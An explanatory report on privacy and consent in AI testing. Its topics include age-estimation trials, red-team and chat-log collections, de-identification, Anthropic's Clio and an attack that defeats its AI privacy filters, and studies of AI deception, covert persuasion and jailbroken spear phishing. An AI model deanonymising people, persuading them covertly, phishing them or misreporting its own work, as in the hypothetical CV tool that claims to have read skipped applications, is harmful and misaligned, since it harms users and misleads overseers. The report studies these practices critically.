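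The software appeared to be biased by gender and skin colour when tested on real photos, but by gender, hair length, age and facial hair when tested on synthetic faces. One explanation is that darker-skinned women in the real photos more often had short hair, which the software treated as a sign of a man. If so, the company can use the real photos to find out who receives more wrong answers and the synthetic faces to find out what to fix.

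Testing face recognition with synthetic faces is harder, because a synthetic person has no true identity. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) generated 48,000 pairs of faces and collected 555,000 human judgements, including whether the two pictures in a pair seemed to show the same person. Three recognition models were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces, which broadly agrees with tests on real people. But human judges also make mistakes, and may make more with faces from groups they rarely see.

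Generators usually learn from scraped photos, so using synthetic faces does not fully avoid the problem of consent. The generators can also reproduce gaps in those photos, for example by drawing older dark-skinned women less realistically.

### Age checks and the Australian trial

Facial age estimation software guesses how old someone is from a picture, so that a website can turn away children without asking everyone for identity documents. Testers can use invented 13-year-olds to test a chatbot, but to measure how often this software lets 12-year-olds through, they need pictures of real 12-year-olds with known ages.

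Australia held a large trial of age checks while it prepared to bar under-16s from social media accounts. The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. A British company, the Age Check Certification Scheme, ran the trial. Its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B Methodology & Ethics* (2025) describes visits to 11 schools and other sites in five states and territories, with about 1,250 to 1,300 participants.

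Schools and parents received information packs and videos. Parents gave consent through an online service, and the children also opted in. The team recorded month and year of birth and cultural background, but not names or addresses. Teachers were present at every session. After one error with consent, the team deleted the affected data.

#### How often the checks were wrong

The table shows how often facial age estimation let people through two age limits. The figures come from the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025).

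| True age | Let through a 13+ check | Let through a 16+ check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under-13s) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |
| 18 | Nearly 100% | 98% |

At the 16+ limit, the software let through almost three-quarters of 15-year-olds and blocked 14% of 16-year-olds. These figures leave out two vendors that performed consistently badly. The report's text puts the shares of 16- and 17-year-olds wrongly blocked at 8.5% and 2.6%, but its table gives 13.9% and 8.7%.

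A website can let fewer children through by setting a buffer. For example, it might let in people who look at least 19 and ask anyone who looks a little younger for another form of proof. But many 16- and 17-year-olds would then have to show identity documents, which age estimation was supposed to make unnecessary.

The published margins of error are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if every test were independent. The 13+ results come from about 15,000 tests, many times the number of children in the trial, so the same faces must appear repeatedly.

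#### Errors by group

Age estimates were wrong by an average of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest, a difference of 18%. The Age Check Certification Scheme considered differences of up to 20% acceptable, borrowing the "four-fifths rule" that US regulators use to compare hiring rates, which was not designed for errors in age. An average error also doesn't show whether the software overestimates a group's ages, which lets children in, or underestimates them, which keeps adults out. The trial used a machine-learning model to assign skin types, so some of those labels may be wrong.

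The company found no consistent evidence of worse results for First Nations people but acknowledged that its samples were too small. It had planned for at least 384 people in a subgroup. That is enough to estimate one group's rate to within five percentage points, but often too few to detect a five-point gap between two groups.

Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the *Guardian* analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds. Accuracy can differ this way even if skin tone makes little difference, because people with similar skin tones can have very different ancestries and facial features.

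#### Objections to the consent process

*Stakeholder Advisory Board Minutes* (Burgess, 2025) recorded several objections from the trial's advisers. John Pane, a digital rights advocate, objected that the trial bundled several permissions and did not ask separately about ethnicity and First Nations status, which Australian privacy law treats as sensitive. The organisers agreed to consult their lawyers again. Parents received general assurances about privacy but were not told the practices of each vendor whose software would process their child's face.

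The organisers replied that they had anonymised all the data, used them for one test and deleted them immediately. Deletion is a strong protection, but a photo of a child's face is not anonymous until it is deleted. Another adviser pointed out that some pictures showed school logos on uniforms, which would make a child easier to trace.

The trial did not formally record cases where a parent agreed and the child refused, or the reverse. The organisers considered this outside their purpose and were wary of collecting data just because it might be useful. An anonymous count would have been a reasonable exception, because it could have shown whether children felt able to refuse.

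Oversight was less independent than the trial's description of its ethics committee suggests. Most members came from the organisations running the trial, and the chair also led the trial's work on data and ethics. Pane resigned from the advisory board in August 2025 over the preliminary findings and how the trial had presented them, according to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*.

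### Age tests on government photographs

The US standards institute NIST runs a continuing test of age-estimation software and did not recruit children for it. The first report in the current series, in 2024, used more than 11 million photos from government records, such as visa applications and border crossings. People, or their parents, had supplied these photos for other purposes. Developers send NIST their software and do not receive the photos. This protects the people in them much better than publication would, but does not give them a choice about being included.

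This approach makes it easier to compare software over time. In 2014, the best program was wrong by an average of 4.3 years. By October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*, the lowest average error for 13- to 16-year-olds was 1.88 years. The same program correctly placed only 57% of them in that age group, and wrongly accepted 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12.

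NIST also reports accuracy by age, sex, race and region of birth. Differences between groups were shrinking among the newest programs in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Millions of photos allow far more precise comparisons than a few hundred schoolchildren do. But an official photo usually shows someone facing the camera in good light, while a teenager at home may wear a hat, sit in the dark or try to look older. The Australian trial came closer to these conditions, although it did not test extreme lighting.

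### Choices about consent, payment, withdrawal and children

The maker of the interview tool should test it on paid volunteers instead of job applicants. It should get separate permission from them for each of four things: taking their pictures, recording their sensitive traits, sharing the pictures with vendors, and publishing the pictures. A volunteer who would let one laboratory use her face for a month may reasonably refuse to have it in a public collection for decades. Most testers do not need permission to publish.

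Local minimum wages prevent the lowest rates of pay, but people in poorer countries still earn less for accepting the same lasting risk. A single rate for everyone is fairer if the tester can afford it. The tester should set the rate before recruitment and pay people even if they later withdraw, as Sony does. Otherwise, people who have already spent the money may feel unable to leave.

Withdrawals are much easier to honour if the pictures never leave the tester's computers, because copies of a published collection can circulate after someone withdraws. Withdrawals can also change the results. If five of the 40 people in a small group leave, the group's error rate may rise or fall even though the software is the same. The tester should therefore number each version of the collection and run old and new software on the same version.

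Tests on children should require both a parent's consent and the child's own agreement, called assent, and a refusal from either should be final. Asking a whole class at once puts pressure on a child who does not want to be photographed. It is better to let each child answer privately and to offer those who refuse an equally pleasant activity. Payment needs particular care because it gives the parent or school receiving it a reason to persuade the child.

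The hardest choice is how long to keep children's pictures. Deleting them immediately, as the Australian trial did, protects the children best, but then nobody can repeat the original test, and testing the next version of the software requires pictures of new children. If one laboratory kept a small collection and ran every vendor's software itself, fewer children would be exposed over time. Parents and children would have to agree beforehand to this and to a fixed deletion date, and the laboratory should ask the children for consent again when they turn 18 if it still has their pictures.

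## Red-team collections and real users' conversations

Suppose the maker of the CV-screening tool adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. To test it, the maker could pay people to provoke it or study what real applicants type. Either way, the maker collects conversations in which the people typing decide what to reveal, so it has less control over what it collects than a tester who photographs faces.

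A red-teamer testing whether a chatbot will insult people or look up addresses may name a real neighbour. The chatbot may repeat a phone number memorised from its training data. Ordinary users also confide in chatbots. A job applicant asking how to explain a career break may describe a miscarriage and name the manager who made her leave.

### Three published collections

In August 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 attacks on its early chatbots. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 paid US crowdworkers wrote them, with instructions to make the AI "behave badly". The workers knew that Anthropic might publish the transcripts without their names, and were warned not to include personal information about themselves.

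These precautions did less to protect the people the workers wrote about. The researchers found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information from the model. Before publication, they ran a filter that matches text formatted like phone numbers, street addresses, social security numbers and similar data. Some of the addresses it caught did not exist, because the model had made them up. The researchers could not easily tell whether a social security number was real, so they removed every match.

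A pattern filter cannot catch a sentence such as "the head of my old school drinks", and Ganguli and colleagues accept that some personal information may remain. Yet in their documentation they answer "No" to the question of whether anyone could identify a person from the collection. That answer seems too strong, partly because the workers who wrote the attacks might be identifiable from their own writing. Each worker has a code number that links all of their attacks, and about 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the collection, an average of more than 600 conversations each.

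*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a public collection of a million conversations between real users and 25 language models. A group of mostly university researchers collected them from April to August 2023 through a free website where anyone could chat with a model or compare two side by side. The conversations came from about 210,000 internet addresses, and visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. The researchers made their "best efforts" to remove conversations that contained personal information, but kept unsafe ones so that others could study them. An automatic filter flagged about 54,000 conversations, most of them for sexual content, and missed many others that the researchers considered harmful.

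Zheng and colleagues chose 50 of the unsafe conversations in which users had tried to get round a model's safeguards, and gave the same prompts to six models. The share of harmful replies ranged from 16% for Llama 2 to 74% for Alpaca. However, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which reused the collection, points out that these visitors came to probe and compare models. The collection is therefore weak evidence of how often people make such requests in everyday use.

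WildChat asked for consent more clearly. It offered free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to collect the chats, and gathered over a million conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) quotes the plainest of the pop-up messages: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Visitors needed no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. A small number of heavy users wrote a large part of the collection.

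WildChat's creators removed personal information with Presidio, a tool that relies largely on fixed rules. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) looked for personal information that Presidio had missed in 5,000 English conversations, each from a different internet address. A second detection tool found some in over 70% of them. That figure overstates the problem because most of the matches were names of people and organisations, and many of the names came from stories users had requested. But the conversations also contained a real passport number, what looked like working access codes for online services, and private emails that users had pasted in for translation or editing.

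Almost 15% of the conversations touched on sensitive subjects, such as sexual preferences or drug use, which a tool that detects names and numbers is not designed to find. Mireshghallah and colleagues alerted WildChat's creators, who removed more of the data. People who had downloaded the earlier version could still have it.

Other collections reuse conversations that users had shared for another purpose. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) examined about 50,000 ChatGPT histories from people who had used the ShareGPT browser extension. These people may not have expected their chats to appear on a public website, and developers later trained other models on the chats. *sharetrawl*, a 2026 collection of chats that users had published on the open web, has stricter conditions. Its maintainers approve each researcher by hand, forbid attempts to identify anyone, and require researchers to delete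 a conversation on request. These conditions limit careless copying, but they depend on researchers keeping their word.

### De-identifying a chat

De-identification means removing whatever would show who a text is about. Suppose an applicant types this invented message into the maker's chatbot:

"I'm Priya Nair, priya.nair@example.com. I left Larkfield Dental in Hull last March when my MS got worse. I was their only hygienist who did home visits, and Dr Lowe is telling people I was sacked. Should I mention any of this?"

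The first step is to detect the identifying details. Pattern rules easily find the email address, and software trained to recognise names should find the people, the company and the city. Finding the remaining details requires understanding the sentence, and this is now often done with a language model.

| Detail | What can detect it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| priya.nair@example.com | Pattern rule | EMAIL-1 |
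| Priya Nair, Dr Lowe | Name recogniser | PERSON-1, PERSON-2 |
| Larkfield Dental, Hull | Name recogniser | COMPANY-1, CITY-1 |
| last March | Pattern rule | DATE-1 |
| "only hygienist who did home visits" | A reader who understands the context | "worked in healthcare" |
| "my MS" | A reader who understands the context | None, if the test needs it |

The second step is to replace them. Numbered labels keep the message readable, because PERSON-2 is the same person throughout. Invented substitutes, such as a different name and city, look more natural, and if the software misses a real name, a reader cannot easily tell it from the false ones. Some details have to stay. Deleting the illness would ruin a test of whether the chatbot gives good advice about disclosing a disability. Keeping it leaves health data in the message, so the maker would need to restrict access to it.

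The third step is to check the result. The maker can run a different detector over the text, have authorised people read a random sample, and ask a separate team to try to identify the writers. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations with several chatbots, used a language model to check whether the removal had worked, and people reviewed the model's findings.

Small error rates matter in large collections. If a million chats contain two identifying details each and the software catches 99% of them, 20,000 details remain. Reading a sample gives only limited reassurance. Reviewers who read 300 random chats and find nothing can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all chats contain a leftover detail, which could still mean nearly 10,000 chats.

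### What language models can recover

Even when every name is removed from a text, the rest can still identify the writer. Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 Hacker News users who had publicly linked their professional profiles. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed the direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the internet. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

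This design let the researchers check every answer without exposing anyone who was trying to stay anonymous. It also made the task easier, because people who link their real names probably take less care over what they write. A harder test used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some details. The agent examined the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine to be right, though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this.

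A model can also infer facts about a person without finding a name. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age group, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people openly described themselves, then asked a freely downloadable language model to infer the three facts from the remaining messages.

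On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It needed only the first 5% of a history to reach most of its score for country and gender. The country result is the least surprising, because some histories may still have contained place names. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it also removed place names.

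The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to label users who asked technical questions as men and users who wrote fluent English as Americans. It took half of the women for men, got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. If an auditor used such a model to test whether a chatbot treats women worse, the audit would count as women the users whose writing fits the model's stereotype of women, and it would count female programmers as men.

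Knowing that someone is probably a young woman in Nigeria narrows the search for her, even though it does not identify her, and may reveal something she chose not to state. The maker of the hiring chatbot should therefore treat de-identified chats as pseudonymised data. Removing identifiers reduces the harm if a file leaks, but the chats are rarely safe to publish. Leaving out any code that links one person's conversations removes much of the material that these inferences rely on.

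### Leak tests with real emails

Some tests check whether a model will reveal information about real people, so they need text that contains it. They usually use the emails of employees at Enron, the failed energy company. A US regulator published the emails while investigating the company, and researchers commonly use a version with about half a million messages from roughly 150 people. Neither the employees nor the friends and relatives who had written to them agreed to this.

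The collection is convenient for testing because many language models were trained on it. A tester can give a model part of an email, or an employee's name, and compare the reply with the true address or phone number. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) found that models had memorised some email addresses but were poor at connecting an address with its owner's name. An attacker looking for a particular person's address would therefore usually have failed with those models.

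The Enron emails have become a weak test as well as an intrusive one. Copies are all over the internet, so a model may memorize them more thoroughly than it would an ordinary person's messages. A developer can also filter out this one collection, and its model would then pass the test while still leaking other people's details.

Planted secrets are usually the better choice for a developer because they expose nobody. An outside tester cannot plant anything in a model that has already finished training, but can still check for a different kind of leak, in which a system reveals information it holds while running. For example, a chatbot's maker could give it files on 50 invented applicants, then pose as one of them and ask about the others. If the chatbot reveals another applicant's illness, the maker has found the fault without using real records. To test for memorised training data, outsiders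 can use details of people who have agreed to the test, or text that is already public and harmless.

### Studying live conversations with an AI reader

Companies that run chatbots hold far more conversations than any published collection contains. Staff could not read them all, and most users would not want staff to. Several companies now have a language model read the conversations and report only patterns.

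#### Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic's system is called Clio, or more recently Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software puts similar answers into groups, or clusters, and discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
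3. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each cluster, again without private details.
4. A model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. This includes facts that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff.

The analyst sees the titles, summaries and sizes of the clusters. To test accuracy, the researchers invented 19,476 conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

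Clio's analysis of a million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, showed that coding was the most common use. It also showed that Anthropic's safety filters often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and often missed sexual material when the user asked for a translation of it. Clio also found many accounts making near-identical requests for search-engine spam. None of those conversations broke the rules on its own, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have let them pass.

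How much Anthropic's staff can see of users' conversations depends on the purpose. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that employees get no access to raw conversations, but this promise covers only studies of general usage. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may then read flagged conversations. That is reasonable for stopping abuse, but users should know that both versions of Clio exist.

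The minimum cluster sizes also hide rare harms. Suppose the maker's chatbot advised 12 applicants to lie about a disability, and the minimum is 50 conversations. Those applicants' conversations would be left out of the results or grouped into a larger cluster with a name like "advice on applications". Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

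Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because differential privacy is hard to apply to written summaries. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested how well its layers protect against an attacker in *CLIOPATRA*. They built a local copy of the system and filled it with real WildChat conversations and invented medical ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and who could add conversations to the system, recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats. The AI check did not detect major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats as the total number of chats grew.

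Anthropic questioned how practical the attack would be but acknowledged the risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. A later outside audit by Imperial College London could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider an attacker who adds conversations. Their experiment shows that someone can design an input that defeats several imperfect filters in a row, though it does not show that anybody's real history has leaked.

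In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams use the system, each on about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the teams wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it with the teams. A team at Stanford found that people gave Claude consequential work, such as tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations.

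That figure depends on what Claude counts as consequential. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The teams practised on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations from Claude's users, who do less casual and creative writing. A better check would be to ask a few hundred users to let a person read their conversations, and then compare that person's answers with Claude's.

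#### Whether ChatGPT answers differently by name

ChatGPT can remember a user's name, which often suggests gender or ethnicity. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested for bias by changing the user's name on real requests and comparing the responses. This is the same idea as sending out paired CVs, except that the requests are real. A language model looked for and described differences in the responses, so the researchers could study the patterns without reading private chats.

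OpenAI reported no overall difference in answer quality. Where answers varied with the name, it judged that fewer than 1% of the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

Even a small percentage can affect many people on a popular service. The estimate also depends on the AI reader, which may miss a stereotype that it shares with the model it is judging. To check this, the researchers had people rate some public conversations. Its ratings matched theirs over 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial ones, so the finding on gender is more reliable. The study also doesn't cover users who reveal their background through dialect or subject matter instead of a name.

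#### Counting conversations about suicide and emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

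On a service with 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. But rare events are hard to count. If 500 of a million messages express suicidal thoughts, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. Its count would be almost three times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

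Someone therefore has to check a sample of the flagged messages, which are among the most private a company holds. In its account, OpenAI does not explain who, if anyone, read them. It does describe the work of more than 170 clinicians, some of whom rated over 1,800 of the models' responses to serious mental health situations. In 71% to 77% of cases, these raters agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable, which limits how precise any automatic score can be.

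After an update to its GPT-5 model, OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses in real mental health conversations had fallen by 65%. On a set of hard test cases, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesired responses. These results need not match, because the comparisons involve different models and cases. However, OpenAI trained and scored the model with the same written guidelines, and a model can learn to satisfy a guideline without always giving a distressed person an answer that a clinician would consider good.

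#### Tests built from production chats

Counting shows how often a situation arises, but a developer also wants to know how a new model will behave before anyone uses it. One way to find out is to replay production chats, which are conversations from a service in real use. The developer removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off just before one of the chatbot's replies, and has the new model write that reply. Another model then scores the new reply.

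Replaying recorded conversations gives the new model realistic input, which matters because models often recognise invented tests. It works well for only one reply at a time. If the old chatbot told a user to see a doctor and the new one does not, the user's next recorded message ("I've booked an appointment") no longer makes sense. Testing the rest of the conversation would require a simulated user, with the weaknesses simulated users have. The real users were also talking to the old model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things.

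OpenAI publishes scores on its Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult cases meant to be closer to real use than its older tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976 and the score for requests about personal data rose from 0.876 to 0.908, while the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. Because the cases are deliberately hard, a score of 0.908 does not mean that the model mishandles 9% of ordinary requests about personal data.

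### Whether users agreed to be test material

Most people who tell a chatbot about a divorce or an illness are looking for help. The company's privacy policy may allow it to analyse their conversations, but few will have read the policy with a safety test in mind. Users may also assume that a deleted chat is gone, though a court can order the company to keep it.

The usual reply is that real use reveals harms that no invented prompt would, and there is good evidence for part of this. The spam accounts that Clio found were visible only as a pattern across real conversations, and no developer would have guessed from a list of dangerous topics that its filters were blocking people who wanted help with a CV. A company can also learn only from real conversations how often people discuss suicide with its chatbot, which it needs to know to decide how many staff and safeguards to assign.

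The case for using real chats is weaker when the harm is already known. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where ChatGPT's safeguards had fallen short. Outside testers posing as teenagers found a similar weakness in chatbots. Once a company knows about such a weakness, it can write its own long conversations and repeat the test after every update, without going back to the chats of people in distress. Real chats are most valuable for discovering problems and measuring how common they are, and much less necessary for routine testing.

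The consent a company needs should also depend on what it does with the conversations. If a model counts topics, reports only large groups, and keeps no link to accounts, the intrusion is small. A clearly announced opt-out then seems enough, at least for adults and where the law does not require more. Having a person read a conversation intrudes much more and should require the user's agreement, unless there is a specific sign of danger or abuse. Publication should always require separate, explicit consent, because nobody can take back the copies. WildChat's pop-up gets that consent from the person who clicked it, but not from the friends and colleagues whose emails that person pasted in.

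Paying people to donate their conversations, as Zaman and Garimella did, is a good alternative when a test needs whole histories. Donors can review a file and remove anything they want to keep private before they share it. Donors will differ from other users, and the most troubled users are perhaps the least likely to take part, so donated chats are better for studying how a chatbot responds than for estimating how many people are in distress.

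As with a disability survey, the maker of the hiring chatbot should make sure the employer cannot see who opted out or what anyone typed. The maker could also put a notice above the text box asking applicants not to name other people or describe their health unless the question requires it. Some will do so anyway, but the maker will not have to find and remove the details that others leave out.

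## Testing whether AI systems deceive or manipulate people

Recorded conversations show what people tell a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot could talk them into something. Researchers who test AI deception ask how well a system can persuade or trick people, and whether it misleads the people it works for. To answer the first question, they might test whether a job applicant would click a link from a fake recruiter. This takes real participants and often their personal details, because a scam may work better if it mentions someone's actual job. For the second question, they might test whether a CV-screening tool reports reading all 10,000 applications after skipping 400. Everyone in that test can be fictional, but the setting has to be believable.

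### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to join these debates. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed a public archive of 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments.

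For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked a winner, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic, and others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For the personalised replies, a model first read the user's posting history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told that model that the users had given informed consent, which was untrue.

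The accounts also claimed false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that posed as a survivor of statutory rape and another that posed as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found such first-person claims in 43% of the comments.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They had checked every comment by hand for harm, and they considered the topic important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments.

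The faculty's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch reports that the researchers did not follow it. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers never sought approval to switch to personalised replies. An ethics review gives participants little protection if researchers can ignore its advice and then change the study.

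Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced formal legal demands over what he called an "improper and highly unethical experiment". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important, but the researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee now plans to review studies more strictly and wants to consult online communities before experiments.

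The researchers' withdrawn draft reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. Pursuit points out that the study did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. A delta also shows only what someone wrote in public that day, and the change of view may not last. The researchers therefore profiled and misled users for a result that is hard to rely on.

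### A debate experiment with consent

A year earlier, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had studied personalised persuasion with 820 volunteers in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. The volunteers supplied their own age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debated a set topic online with either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent could see these details. Participants learned afterwards whether they had debated a person or an AI.

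When GPT-4 had the personal details, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people without such details. For example, an increase of that size would raise a 40% chance to about 55%. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

The experiment isolated the effect of personal details without guessing anyone's ethnicity from old posts. The setting was artificial, however, because the researchers assigned each person a topic and a side to argue. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the opinions the Zurich researchers wanted to study, which people had chosen to defend in public.

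### Phishing tests

Phishing uses fraudulent messages to try to make someone click a link or reveal information. To test personalised phishing, a researcher has to gather facts about people and then try to fool them.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and university email lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", but the researchers did not mention phishing or click tracking. An AI agent then searched the web and wrote profiles of the participants in the two groups that received AI-written emails. An ethics board had reviewed the plan. After the study, everyone received a full debriefing with advice on phishing and on reducing their online traces.

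| Type of email | People who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind the 54% figure could be from about a third to three-quarters. The study shows that the AI emails worked much better than the ordinary one, but not that they equalled the experts' emails. The profiles also affected people who had never signed up. The researchers published an example profile of a member of their own team, and it included a colleague's name.

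The 2025 test with Reuters involved 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Heiding and Lermen (2025) write in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that the volunteers consented to "a behavioral study on emails". MediaPost reports that they were unpaid and gave no banking information. Each received one to three messages, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link, which took them straight to a page explaining the study. Some of them later gave interviews. Heiding and Lermen do not mention a debriefing for the 96 people who did not click, who also had a right to know what the study was about.

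The 91 emails written with Meta's AI drew 8 clicks, while the 33 written with OpenAI's drew none. This does not show that OpenAI's model is worse at deceiving people, because a batch of 33 would draw no clicks about 22% of the time even if every email had the same 4.5% chance of drawing one. International Finance notes that the test was not designed to compare the chatbots.

The largest of these tests took place inside a university's phishing-awareness training. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, worked with the university's data protection office, security team and administration to email 7,741 people. Generic messages fooled 3.9% of recipients, AI-personalised ones 10.0% and messages that humans had personalised 24.2%. The researchers searched the web for each address and ran the language models on their own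 computers, so they did not have to send the resulting profiles to an AI company. A test like this gives a much better estimate for an ordinary workplace than a few dozen volunteers can. But an institution's permission does not mean its employees have agreed, and staff may find it hard to refuse training.

### Whether asking first spoils the result

Heiding and colleagues had a good reason not to use the word "phishing", since people who expect a phishing email will look for one. The Zurich researchers' argument defends much more secrecy. They needed to hide which comments came from AI, but not the whole experiment. The moderators could have announced that some accounts would be part of a study over the coming months and let people opt out. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked beforehand.

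The best test of whether consent spoils such a study is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states. They told participants in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, but did not reveal the topic or the method. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

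The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The warning in the consent form clearly didn't make people immune to persuasion, but it might have weakened the covert arguments, which Velez and colleagues list as a limitation. A more obvious reason for the small covert effect is that 40% of the covert group never saw the policy mentioned. Even among people who received an argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations.

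The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, although both groups used it about equally. Giving half the participants a vague consent form and the other half a detailed one would test more directly how much the warning matters.

Requiring consent can also skew a study's sample, because people who agree to join may differ from those who don't. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand ended up in the experiment. About 83% of participants had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in their states. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the groups fair, but the size of the effect may differ in the wider population.

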